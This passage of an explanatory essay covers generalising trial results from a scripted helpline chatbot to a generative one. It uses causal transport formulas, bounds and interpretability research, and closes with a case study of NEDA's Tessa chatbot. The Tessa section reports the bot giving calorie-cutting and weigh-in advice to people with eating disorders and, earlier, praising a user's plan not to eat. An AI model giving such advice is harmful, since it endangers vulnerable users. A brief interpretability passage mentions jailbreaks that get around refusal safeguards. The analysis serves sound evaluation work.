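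The difficulty comes when the odds change, as they may if a supplier updates a hosted model without telling the charity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that if a before-and-after study spans a silent update, researchers can mistake the difference between versions for an effect of the treatment. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how access to language models affects people's performance. They sorted the problems the experts described into nine groups and rated how specific each was to language models. Only the problem of ensuring that participants receive the treatment the study specified got the highest rating. One proposed remedy is access to fixed snapshots of a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also advises researchers to use a fixed model version,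 and criticizes many existing guidelines for assuming that the treatment doesn't change.

Pinning a version keeps the system from changing during a new trial, but it doesn't show that an old trial's results apply to the new version. Researchers can sometimes argue that a change is irrelevant. If the charity moves the scripted bot to a faster server and callers barely notice, few people would demand another trial. That argument is harder to make when the new system composes its sentences instead of using stored ones, because the sentences are presumably what helped or harmed people.

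### Joining old data on messages to new data on the bot

Callers never see the bot's software, only its messages. If two systems affect callers only through the messages they send, what the charity learned about the effects of messages is still useful after it replaces the system. In the graph, an arrow runs from the bot to the message $M$ and another from the message to the outcome $Y$, with no arrow directly from bot to outcome. Replacing the script changes which messages people get but not what a given message does to them. Writing $g$ for the generative bot, the transport formula is

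$$P^*(y \mid do(g)) = \sum_m P(y \mid do(m))\, P^*(m \mid do(g))$$

The left-hand factor inside the sum comes from old data on how people fare after each kind of message, and the other factor comes from new data on how often the generative bot sends each kind. Collecting the new data can be quick and safe. Chou and colleagues describe shadow evaluation, in which a company runs a new model on the same live inputs as the current one but shows users only the current model's replies.

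This formula resembles the one for the drinking diary, which Bareinboim and Pearl illustrate with a biological marker that lies between a treatment and a disease. Their outcome factor, $P(y \mid do(x), z)$, allows the treatment to affect people in ways that bypass the marker. Using that factor here would require outcomes for people who had used the generative bot, and the source has none. The outcome factor therefore has to leave out the system, which requires a stronger assumption.

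Suppose the helpline sends type A messages, which give general encouragement, and type B messages, which give specific advice about cutting down. Within a day, 1% of callers come to harm after a type A message and 2% after a type B message. The script sends 90% type A and 10% type B, so harm follows 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1% of its messages. If a generative bot sends 80% type A and 20% type B, the formula predicts 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.2%, and this can be calculated before any caller uses the bot. This is the strongest case for applying a scripted system's results to a generative one, and it depends on three conditions.

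*Complete mediation* requires that the system affect callers only through its messages. But callers may follow the same message more readily if they believe the bot has understood them. A bot that can discuss anything may also keep people from phoning a doctor. The charity could test the effect of belief by sending everyone identical messages and telling a random half that an AI wrote them. Chou and colleagues caution more generally that researchers can rarely establish mediation without further assumptions or specially designed experiments.

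The categories must also be narrow enough that messages within each one have similar effects. A message type combines several features, such as tone and length, that could each affect the outcome. The 1% figure for type A is an average over the encouraging messages that the clinicians wrote. If the language model's encouragement is more effusive, or three times as long, the figure may not apply to it.

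*The message and the outcome must have no unmeasured common cause.* Suppose 10% of callers are in crisis. They come to harm 2% of the time and other callers 1% of the time, whatever message they get. If the script sends type B to exactly the callers in crisis, the logged harm rate will be 1% after type A and 2% after type B, just as before. The formula still predicts 1.2% for the new bot, but the true rate would stay at 1.1% because the messages don't affect harm.

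A script's choices are easier to account for than a clinician's because its rules use only what callers type, which the charity has in its logs. But a deterministic script sends the same reply to everyone who types the same thing, so the charity can't compare different replies among those callers. It would have to match callers on a coarser description, such as severity, and assume that this captures everything relevant. Alternatively, it could have the script choose at random between two messages whenever clinicians consider both acceptable.

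Safety results from the old system carry over to the new one only if the old system sent every type of message that the new one sends. This overlap is harder to ensure than overlap between two groups of people, because a generative bot's messages don't come from a fixed list.

Researchers have tried a version of this method on real text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, start from a source in which readers rated randomly assigned texts, and estimate the average response to a different collection of texts. With $n$ source texts $m_i$ and responses $Y_i$, their estimate is

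$$\hat{\mu}^* = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P^*(m_i)}{P(m_i)}\, Y_i$$

The fraction is an overlap weight for texts instead of people. On the helpline, each type A message would count as 80/90 = 0.89 messages and each type B message as 20/10 = 2. Real texts rarely repeat, so Lin and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier that predicts which collection a text came from, or with a language model's probabilities for each text.

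The researchers then compared their estimates with known responses. The method worked well when they carried results from reviews of musical instruments to reviews of office supplies, using responses they had simulated so that the text explained everything predictable. For sentences that readers had rated as positive or negative, the error was 0.83 standard deviations for the classifier version, 0.38 for the language-model version and 0.90 for a simple prediction model. But on comments from the social networks Reddit and Gab, where the researchers controlled neither collection, the classifier version had an error of 0.26 and the language-model version 0.94. So the method can help considerably, but neither way of estimating the weights was reliable throughout. The outcome in each case was also a reader's judgement of one text, which is much simpler than a caller's health after a conversation.

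Their method also fails if the target includes a text that could never occur in the source. Lin and colleagues give the example of applying results from technical manuals to Shakespeare's poetry.

### Messages that the script never sent

Now suppose that the generative bot sends 80% type A, 19% type B and 1% of a type that the script never sent, such as advice on combining sedatives with alcohol. The known types contribute 0.8 × 1% + 0.19 × 2% = 1.18%. The new type could harm nobody or everybody who receives it, so it adds between 0 and 1 percentage point. The data therefore establish only that harm follows between 1.18% and 2.18% of messages. If $h(m)$ is the harm rate after a known type $m$ and $q$ is the share of messages of unknown types, then

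$$\sum_{m\ \text{known}} P^*(m)\, h(m) \;\le\; r^* \;\le\; \sum_{m\ \text{known}} P^*(m)\, h(m) + q$$

The gap between the bounds is always $q$. If types A and B keep the same proportions to each other, the bounds widen like this:

| Share of messages of a new type | Lowest possible harm | Highest possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 1% | 1.18% | 2.18% |
| 5% | 1.13% | 6.13% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 11.07% |
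| 25% | 0.89% | 25.89% |

If 1% of messages are of new types, the charity can still conclude that the generative bot is riskier than the script, because even the lower bound on its harm rate exceeds 1.1%. If the share is above about 7.7%, the charity can no longer tell which is safer. The upper bound rises faster than the lower bound falls, because harm is rare. One percentage point of new types could nearly double the harm rate, so to guarantee a rate below 1.5%, they could make up no more than about 0.3% of messages. Better estimates for types A and B would not change this.

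Off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one decision rule to estimate how another would perform, has the same gap. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) split the new rule's expected result into the part the records cover and the part they don't. If they assume only that outcomes in the uncovered part lie between a minimum and a maximum, they get bounds like those above, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990. They then narrow the bounds by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar cases can't have very different average outcomes. For example, if clinicians are confident that the harm rate after the new type is within 3 percentage points of the rate after type B, the rate after the new type lies between 0% and 5%, and the bot's overall rate lies between 1.18% and 1.23%.

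That big improvement comes entirely from the clinicians' confidence. Khan and colleagues assume smoothness across people who receive the same action, but the charity needs it across messages. Wording is a poor measure of similarity between messages. "Stop drinking tonight" and "Don't stop drinking tonight" differ by one word, but the first could cause a seizure in a dependent drinker. A measure based on medical meaning would be more plausible, but someone would have to sort the generated messages by meaning without missing the dangerous ones. Khan and colleagues recommend varying the strength of the assumption to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

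### When the new system is safer

A scripted bot can do a great deal of harm by misunderstanding people, so this argument may seem biased against generative systems. If someone types "cant stop shakng", a scripted bot may fail to match the misspelled word and reply with a cheerful message about setting goals, whereas a language model would probably recognise a symptom of withdrawal.

The objection is correct, and the formula can accommodate it if harm depends on the caller's condition $c$ as well as on the message:

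$$r^* = \sum_c P(c) \sum_m P^*(m \mid c)\, h(m, c)$$

Take a new set of figures in which 5% of incoming messages describe withdrawal symptoms. Of these callers, 2% come to harm if the bot refers them to a doctor and 12% if it sends encouragement. Among everyone else, the rate is 1% with the usual replies. The script recognises 40% of the descriptions of withdrawal and the generative bot recognises 90%:

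$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{script: } & 0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times (0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 12\%) = 1.35\% \\
\text{generative: } & 0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times (0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\%) = 1.10\%
\end{aligned}
$$

Both types of message reached callers in withdrawal during the trial, so overlap holds. The script's mistakes make the comparison possible because they provide data on what happens when such callers get encouragement. The generative bot would also keep its advantage if up to about one in 400 of its messages were unfamiliar, because the upper bound on its harm rate would still be below the script's.

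The advantage may be smaller than it looks, though. Severe withdrawal makes people's hands shake, so the callers who mistype their symptoms may be the sickest. If they would have come to more harm whatever the bot sent, the 12% figure exaggerates the effect of encouragement. Before attributing the whole improvement to the new bot, the charity would have to measure how ill these callers were. Finding out whether generative bots do better in practice would require trials that compare the two kinds of system directly.

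The new system's harm rate could therefore be higher or lower than the old one's. The charity can still reach a favourable conclusion from the old data, but only from the parts about messages, and only for messages that the script actually sent.

### Why recorded conversations cannot be replayed

So far each message has stood alone. In a conversation, a caller's next message depends on the bot's last one. If $u_t$ is the caller's message at turn $t$, $m_t$ is the bot's reply and $c_t$ is the whole conversation up to and including $u_t$, the probability of a conversation is

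$$P(u_1) \prod_t \pi(m_t \mid c_t)\, P(u_{t+1} \mid c_t, m_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the bot's rule or model for choosing replies. The operator replaces only $\pi$. But because $m_t$ appears in the caller's factor too, the replacement also changes what callers go on to write. The earlier formula for a bot's failure rate separated the share of each incoming message from the chance of a harmful reply. After the first exchange, a new bot changes both.

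Suppose a scripted bot asked a caller how many drinks she had yesterday, and she answered "six". A tester feeds her first message to the generative bot, which asks what is worrying her. The next recorded reply, "six", doesn't answer that question. The tester could instead give the generative bot the recorded conversation, including the scripted question, and ask only for the next reply. This tests a single reply fairly, but it doesn't put the new bot in the situations that its own earlier replies would have created. Shadow evaluation has the same limit, because users see and respond to the current system's messages.

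Those situations soon become the usual ones. Even if the two bots choose equivalent replies 95% of the time when given the same conversation so far, only 36% of conversations will still match after twenty replies (0.95²⁰). If each reply also has a 1% chance of being of a new type, 18% of conversations will contain at least one such reply by the twentieth. If the charity assumes nothing about conversations containing new types of reply, its upper and lower bounds on the rate of harm per conversation will be 18 percentage points apart.

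Weighting whole conversations doesn't solve the problem. A conversation's weight is the product of its replies' weights, and products of many weights vary enormously. Suppose, for simplicity, that each reply's type is independent of the others and that the bots send the types in the proportions of the bounds example. A conversation with five type A replies and five type B replies then gets a weight of about 14. The script produces only about one of these in every 670 ten-reply conversations, so the estimate depends on a few unusual callers.

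A small difference in wording may not change the outcome. Two conversations can differ and still end in the same referral, and a bot that asks a clarifying question may recover from an early misunderstanding. But the scripted bot's records can't show how often this would happen, because they contain no callers' responses to the new bot's questions.

Users' behavior also changes over weeks. Chou and colleagues note that some people get better at prompting an AI product, while others have a bad early experience and never return, even after the product improves. Callers who discover that the helpline will now answer anything may start asking about medication. A sample of messages from the scripted period would contain few such questions, since callers had no reason to ask them.

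The charity can study whole conversations without exposing callers to the new bot by having another language model play the caller. This produces as many conversations as the charity wants, but they depend on a model of how people respond, and the charity needs evidence that the model is accurate. Chou and colleagues describe a test of "digital twins", language models set up to imitate particular people. The twins predicted individuals' answers better than chance but reproduced only some of the patterns that experiments had found in humans. Chou and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether such simulations can replace live experiments. They note that the case for simulation is strongest where live data are risky to collect, but that errors are also harmful there. A helpline for dependent drinkers is one such setting.

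## How can one know that two systems work alike without testing both?

A transport formula is only as reliable as the diagram it is derived from, and whoever draws that diagram has to make assumptions. If the charity leaves out an $S$ arrow into its callers' reactions, it assumes that people respond to a given message in the same way whichever bot sent it. To be sure of that, the charity would seem to need a study of people using the new bot, but if it had such a study, it would hardly need the old trial.

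Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, described it as a dilemma for researchers who experiment on animals. A rat is a good stand-in for a human only if the disease works the same way in both. But anyone who could show this would already know a great deal about the human disease, which is what the rats were supposed to reveal. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states that to escape the circle, we must justify the inference using facts about the target that don't give us the answer by themselves.

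If findings about scripted bots had usually held for generative ones, perhaps the charity could rely on that track record without understanding why they held. LaFollette and Shanks examine this argument for tests in which researchers give rodents a suspect chemical throughout their lives. Of 26 known human carcinogens, only 12 had caused cancer in rats or mice after long-term feeding or inhalation. Rodents had also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause it in humans.

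Those figures date from the 1980s, but the main objection would apply even if agreement were as high as 80%. Agreement on past chemicals is informative about the next one only if the past ones are representative of it, and judging that takes causal knowledge. Two forms of benzopyrene differ only in the arrangement of their rings, yet one causes cancer in several species and the other doesn't. Similarly, a good record for bots that discuss sleep may not extend to bots that discuss alcohol withdrawal.

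### Comparing only the stages that matter

The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers start with the source, where they can experiment, and work out the stages by which the cause produces its effect. They then compare the source and target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that would change the outcome.

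The work is lighter still if the process has a bottleneck, a late stage through which every effect of the cause must pass. Take the chain

$$C \to A \to B \to E \to Y$$

where $E$ is the bottleneck. Any difference at $A$ or $B$ that stops the cause from working will show up at $E$. So if changing $C$ still changes $E$ in the target, researchers can leave $A$ and $B$ unexamined.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, describes how researchers compared how the three species process the toxin. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison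 very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also caused a characteristic mutation in the livers of living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Without needing to give anyone aflatoxin, the researchers concluded that the rat was the better model.

Steel's method supports the claim that a cause matters in the target, which is weaker than an estimate of how much it matters. Khosrowi adds that the aflatoxin researchers had an advantage because people had already eaten the poison and fallen ill, so the task was to explain an effect that had occurred. Policymakers usually have to predict the effect of something that nobody in the target has yet received. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds, but people in another region might use them for fishing. Until someone hands out nets in the second region, researchers can't learn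 from its malaria data how people there would use them. Khosrowi suggests asking them, but warns that people can misjudge or misreport what they would do.

### The helpline, stage by stage

On the helpline, a bot reads the caller's message, chooses a response and words it, and the caller then reacts.

The two bots almost certainly interpret messages differently, and this can matter a great deal, as it did for the caller who misspelt "shaking". The charity can give both bots the same logged messages and see which descriptions of withdrawal each one recognises. The script leaves a record of the rule it applied, but the language model doesn't, so the charity has to infer the model's interpretation from its reply.

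In the scripted system, a rule chooses one of the 300 stored messages as a separate step. A language model that writes its answer directly makes this choice while wording the reply. A tester can label the finished reply as a referral or as encouragement, but can't easily examine the choice before the reply is written.

A bot's messages affect callers only through their wording. If both bots tell a shaking caller to see a doctor today, it hardly matters that one matched a keyword and the other performed a calculation that nobody can describe. A result can therefore carry over even if the bots work differently inside, as long as their messages affect readers in the same way. The charity should put most of its effort into comparing those messages. Clinicians could read both bots' replies to the same caller message, without knowing which bot wrote which, and judge whether the advice is medically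 equivalent. They would need several replies from the generative bot each time, because its wording varies.

The comparison with aflatoxin is weakest here. Researchers had good reason to expect one person's liver cells to process the poison much as another's do. But a bot that words a thousand replies safely may still word the next one badly when a caller types something unlike the messages in the sample, so the clinicians' judgement covers only the kinds of message they tried.

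The caller's reaction comes after the bottleneck. Some of it will not change, since stopping drinking overnight is equally dangerous for a dependent drinker whichever bot suggests it. But callers may trust a fluent bot more, or argue with it for longer. These differences are likely and would matter, but as with the bed nets, the charity can't observe them until people use the bot. Before then, it could show replies to former callers and ask what they would have done. This is weak evidence, though the charity can collect it without already knowing the answer.

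Even so, combining tests of the new bot's messages with the old trial's evidence about callers meets Khosrowi's requirement, because neither is enough on its own. The inference still depends on callers reacting to the new bot's messages as they did to the script's.

The charity can run the generative bot as often as it likes without putting a caller at risk, whereas a toxicologist can't ethically give people a poison to see what happens. But when the charity tests the new software directly, the old trial adds nothing about how that software behaves and is useful only as evidence about people.

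### What else made the result possible

A cause often works only when certain other factors are present, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls support factors. A television left on can burn a house down if the wiring is faulty and there is something flammable nearby. Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton write the effect of a treatment on person $i$ as $\theta(w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that person's support factors. Two populations then have the same average effect only if $\theta(w_i)$ has the same average in both. For instance, paying parents to send their children to school can't raise attendance where there is no school.

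Research staff read the transcripts during the helpline trial, but nobody reads them now. If the staff also phoned anyone who seemed to be in danger, the trial's low rate of harm would be due to both the script and the staff. Comparing the two bots' messages would not reveal this problem, because it would exist even if every message were identical.

A factor can also be present in both places but play a different causal role in each. In one of Khosrowi's examples, extra teaching helps pupils get more out of school in one population, but in another, pupils who need it are stigmatised by their classmates and get worse results. Adjusting for how many pupils get extra teaching would then make the prediction worse.

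The same could happen on the helpline with loneliness, scored from 0 to 10. Suppose the script's benefit, in percentage points, was 2 + 2 × loneliness, because its evening messages gave lonely callers a routine. Callers in the trial had an average score of 4, so the trial found a benefit of 10 points. Today's callers average 6, so the usual adjustment predicts 14 points. But if lonely callers talk to the generative bot instead of seeing other people, its benefit might be 2 − loneliness. That is −4 points for today's callers, so heavy drinking would be 4 points more common than with the leaflet. The charity would have measured the right trait correctly but wrongly assumed that it changed both bots' benefits in the same way.

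An intervention can even destroy its own support factors. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. Then landowners, who now had to harvest quickly, found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire their poorer neighbours, so they no longer needed to offer the feasts and harvest bonuses that had secured labour. A charity whose bot can answer any question might likewise end the night shift of volunteers who used to catch the bot's mistakes.

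### Can anyone know enough to draw the diagram?

Deaton and Cartwright accept that Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems show what follows from given causal facts, but object that those facts are hard to obtain. Randomisation is valuable because it gives an answer to researchers who don't know what else affects the outcome. Deaton and Cartwright argue that applying the answer elsewhere requires "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure", which removes that advantage.

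Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that running a trial and transporting its result require different knowledge. A trial removes the need to know why people choose a treatment. Transporting its result requires knowing how two populations differ, and researchers may know much more about that, for instance because they partly control who enters a trial. He also argues that his theory is complete, meaning that any other method must either make the assumptions the theory requires or replace them with others. On this view, rejecting the theory because its assumptions are too strong doesn't help.

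Writing assumptions down also lets other people attack them. According to Pearl and Bareinboim, that is also why researchers keep them private, because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption looks like endorsing it. A warning that "the trial may not generalise" gives a critic nothing to test, but the charity could test the claim that callers react to a given message in the same way whichever bot sends it. If the claim fails, the charity knows which arrow to add to its diagram, and the rest of the diagram may still be correct.

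This is a good defence of stating assumptions, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about where they come from. Completeness is relative to a diagram, so it can't show that the diagram is right. Pearl's example of a difference that researchers understand is recruitment, which concerns people. When an operator replaces the system, researchers would need to understand how the new system produces its replies. A script's authors understand this, but a language model's developers can know how they trained it without knowing what it will write to a particular caller.

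Chou and colleagues disagreed about whether companies should require teams to supply hypotheses or causal diagrams before each experiment. Some favoured the requirement, while others expected it to produce false precision and poor answers from annoyed colleagues. In practice, criticising a diagram that someone drew just to complete a form may not teach anyone much, even though the diagram is explicit.

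### Looking inside the model

Researchers could try to learn how the generative system works by looking inside it. They can read and alter every number in a language model as it runs, and interpretability research uses this access to look for the internal structures behind the model's behaviour.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about these structures have the same problem of transport. In their example, researchers find that certain internal values predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request. This shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. If altering those values makes the model refuse more often, they do influence refusal on the prompts tested. That doesn't show that they are the only mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.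 Establishing what change would have prevented a particular harmful reply goes a step further, and extending that finding to other prompts requires a causal model of the system.

Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers blur these distinctions. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The researchers call this a pilot and interpret it cautiously, because they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which may only reflect the habits of the field. The failures they cite from other work are more telling. Edits to a fact in a model have failed when someone paraphrased the question, and classifiers trained on internal values have failed on new kinds of text.

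They recommend that researchers state three things:

- the exact quantity they want to know (the estimand);
- the changes to the model that would reveal it (the intervention class);
- the explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart (the equivalence class).

They illustrate the last with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A magnet will distinguish them, but looking at them or weighing them will not. They also propose using transportability theory to predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit should work on. This is still a research question, and they leave testing the predictions to future work.

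Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others the rival view that researchers should judge an interpretability method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. They answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail in use. LaFollette and Shanks had made much the same point about rodents. The practical approach may still be the better way to find useful tools, but it can't by itself establish how far they can be trusted on untested inputs.

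Some internal features recur from one model to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways parts of two models might correspond: in what they do, when they appear in training, where they sit, how they connect to other parts, and how their numerical weights are arranged. Trott examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, in four sizes of the Pythia model family, with nine versions of each size that differed in their random starting point. Heads that look mainly at the preceding word, or fragment of a word, appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes. Their position in the model varied considerably more than their timing.

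This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The models were small, closely related and trained on the same data, and the behaviour was about as simple as a language model's behaviour gets. Trott also notes that a head's attention pattern alone does not establish its function.

For the charity's original question, looking inside the model helps very little. The script has no attention heads and no training, so only one of Trott's five kinds of correspondence, the one about function, clearly applies, and the charity can compare functions more directly by reading the replies. Looking inside is more promising when a supplier replaces one language model with a closely related one. If researchers had found internal values that made the old model refer callers in withdrawal to a doctor, they could check whether altering the corresponding values in the new model had the same effect. If it didn't,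 they would have good reason to distrust the old results. Even if it did, they would have shown this only for the messages they tried, and would still need a reason to expect the same mechanism to operate on new ones.

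## What went wrong when the Tessa chatbot gained generative answers?

The charity with the alcohol helpline is invented, but the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had a very similar experience. Researchers at several universities built Tessa, a scripted chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with NEDA's funding. After a favourable trial, NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass, the company that ran the software, enabled Tessa to generate answers. In May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss tips to people who had come to it about eating disorders.

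### The trial of the scripted version

Tessa led users through an introduction and eight short conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, healthy eating and exercise. It offered the conversations in a fixed order and encouraged users to complete two a week. The researchers already had an online version of the programme. It worked better with human moderators, but they made it too expensive to offer widely. The researchers hoped a chatbot could provide some of the encouragement that moderators gave.

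*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list, and followed them for six months. According to The Hospitalist (2022), 352 women got the chatbot and 348 joined the waiting list, and the participants' average age was 21.

| Outcome, chatbot compared with waiting list | 3 months | 6 months |
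|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape (standard deviations) | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms (standard deviations) | −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Odds ratio for staying free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 (1.26 to 3.59) |
| Depression, anxiety, acceptance of the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |

The odds ratios look more impressive than the other results, but an odds ratio of two means that fewer than twice as many women stayed well. If 80% of the waiting-list group had stayed free of a disorder for six months, an odds ratio of 2.13 would put the chatbot group at about 89%. That would still be a valuable result for a cheap text-message programme. The effect on weight and shape concerns was small, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, and the trial's other main target, acceptance of the thin ideal, did not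 improve. The psychiatrist Evelyn Attia told The Hospitalist that using a waiting list for comparison makes it hard to know how Tessa compares with other kinds of help.

The trial excluded women with an active eating disorder, according to Gulf News Blog's *A chatbot could help prevent eating disorders, new study finds* (2022). Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis who led the trial, explained that the bot was not meant for people who already had a clinical disorder.

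### Bad replies from a good script

The trial measured only average outcomes. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence on individual conversations. Over six months, the developers read transcripts containing 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and about 105,000 messages from the bot.

Some of Tessa's worst replies were misplaced praise. When Tessa asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves, one wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. The stored reply urged her to keep recognising her great qualities. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident, and suggested working towards feeling that way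 more often. Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa praised her hard work.

In each case the stored reply did not fit the comment. The developers replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and used a component that classified a comment's tone as positive, negative or unsure, so that the bot could choose a suitable stored reply. After these changes, if a user wrote "Don't eat", the bot would thank them for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the bot no longer praised the user for planning to starve but still did nothing about the plan.

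Other faults came from keywords. When one user used the words "hurting myself" to describe the effect of negative conversations about her body, she set off the bot's suicide questions. The exchange looped until she gave up. The developers switched off most keyword triggers but kept the crisis module, accepting some false alarms to avoid missing a real crisis. Their changes could also cause faults. After they added a reminder in January 2020, the command for stopping messages failed, and some users who typed "STOP" kept receiving them.

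From 10 March 2020 the team read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only minor errors. That result is reassuring about the repaired script, although the reviewers used no fixed criteria and did not check how often they agreed. The team recommended continuing to read transcripts even after a program is "finalized".

*Challenges in Designing an Eating Disorders Prevention Chatbot* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the review, reports no evidence that the repairs improved users' outcomes. The programme's benefit may not have depended much on individual replies, or the outcome measures may have been too coarse to detect a few bad ones. Either way, average outcomes alone would have given little warning that Tessa was praising people for harmful ideas.

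### From the upgrade to the shutdown

Cass, formerly called X2AI, had run Tessa's software from the start. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described the 2022 change as a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature", according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The feature used a generative model, so Tessa was no longer limited to stored replies.

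In October 2022 NEDA passed on a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity. Tessa had advised her to eat fruit between meals instead of "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The text soon disappeared from the bot. Rauws says a second incident followed in early 2023, this time involving a generated answer, and that NEDA reported it to Cass. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says she does not know which incident he means.

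Meanwhile NEDA decided to close its human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used in the previous year. On 31 March 2023, the chair of its board told staff on a call to expect "a transition to Tessa", according to a recording quoted in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA later denied that the chatbot was a replacement. Fitzsimmons-Craft said in the WHYY report that Tessa "can't go off the rails".

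NEDA was also still relying on the old evidence. In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023), its spokesperson described Tessa as "a rule-based, guided conversation" that followed predetermined pathways. The spokesperson cited a test on 700 women, 375 of whom had rated Tessa 100% helpful. But the published trial had assigned only 352 women to the chatbot, so some of those ratings must have come from other users, perhaps women who tried it after their time on the waiting list. The trial was published in December 2021, before the upgrade, so none of its participants could have rated the generated answers.

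Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, decided to try Tessa in late May after hearing about the helpline's closure. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, its suggestions included "healthy eating habits". She asked for details, and it recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that it also recommended calorie tracking and daily weigh-ins during their 35-minute exchange.

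According to Maxwell in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA officials first called her account a lie in a post, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. The psychologist Alexis Conason told Scripps News that Tessa gave her similar advice after she told it that she hated her body (*Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*). On 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

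Cass had taken some precautions. Rauws said in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the generative feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers, and that Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider about losing weight. These precautions were meant to prevent false information, but the advice may have been accurate by ordinary medical standards. Doctors told the newspaper that losing one or two pounds a week could be safe for someone who needs to lose weight for health reasons, but that the same advice is inappropriate for someone with anorexia.

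### What the people involved dispute

*Did NEDA agree to the change?* Rauws says that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be right, because a contract can permit upgrades in general without requiring notice of each one. The news reports quote no contract clause that would settle the matter. NEDA's description of Tessa to Vice fits Thompson's account, since NEDA had little to gain from denying a feature it knew about when any user could disprove the denial. Cass was also slow to be clear in public. When the Wall Street Journal first asked whether Tessa had an AI component, Rauws said that some of the company's chatbots used generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them.

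Rauws says the advice about snacks was "pre-scripted language". Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it and it was not part of their original program. Both statements could be true. Chan and colleagues mention that Tessa used ready-made modules from the company's wider platform, such as those for crises and swearing. The snack advice could also have been stored text that someone at the company wrote, though this is only a guess. If Rauws is right, the unsuitable dietary advice came from a script rather than generative AI. People can guarantee that a scripted bot will never give certain advice only if they know everything in the script and control who can add to it.

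Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, say Tessa was never purely rule-based, because its tone detector was a proprietary AI algorithm. Chan and colleagues had themselves called Tessa a "hybrid model". The reply about "great qualities", which Sharp and colleagues offer as evidence, is a poor example because it was a standard message for everyone who answered the question, and tone detection was part of the repair. A better example is the user who declined a challenge with "No, sorry". The bot classified this as a positive answer and congratulated her.

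The tone detector could therefore choose the wrong message but could not write a new one. Even though an AI component helped select its replies, Tessa was scripted before the upgrade in the sense that it could not give a diet plan that nobody had written. Sharp and colleagues warn more broadly that researchers can't assume results for rule-based chatbots will apply to AI chatbots, or that results for an AI chatbot will still hold after a software upgrade. That warning applies whether or not Tessa is classified as scripted.

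### A new system and new users

Tessa's treatment version changed in 2022, but so had its users. The trial had admitted only women who passed a screening test, whereas NEDA's website attracted people with every kind of interest in eating disorders. Crossing the two changes gives four situations, and the public evidence about them is very uneven:

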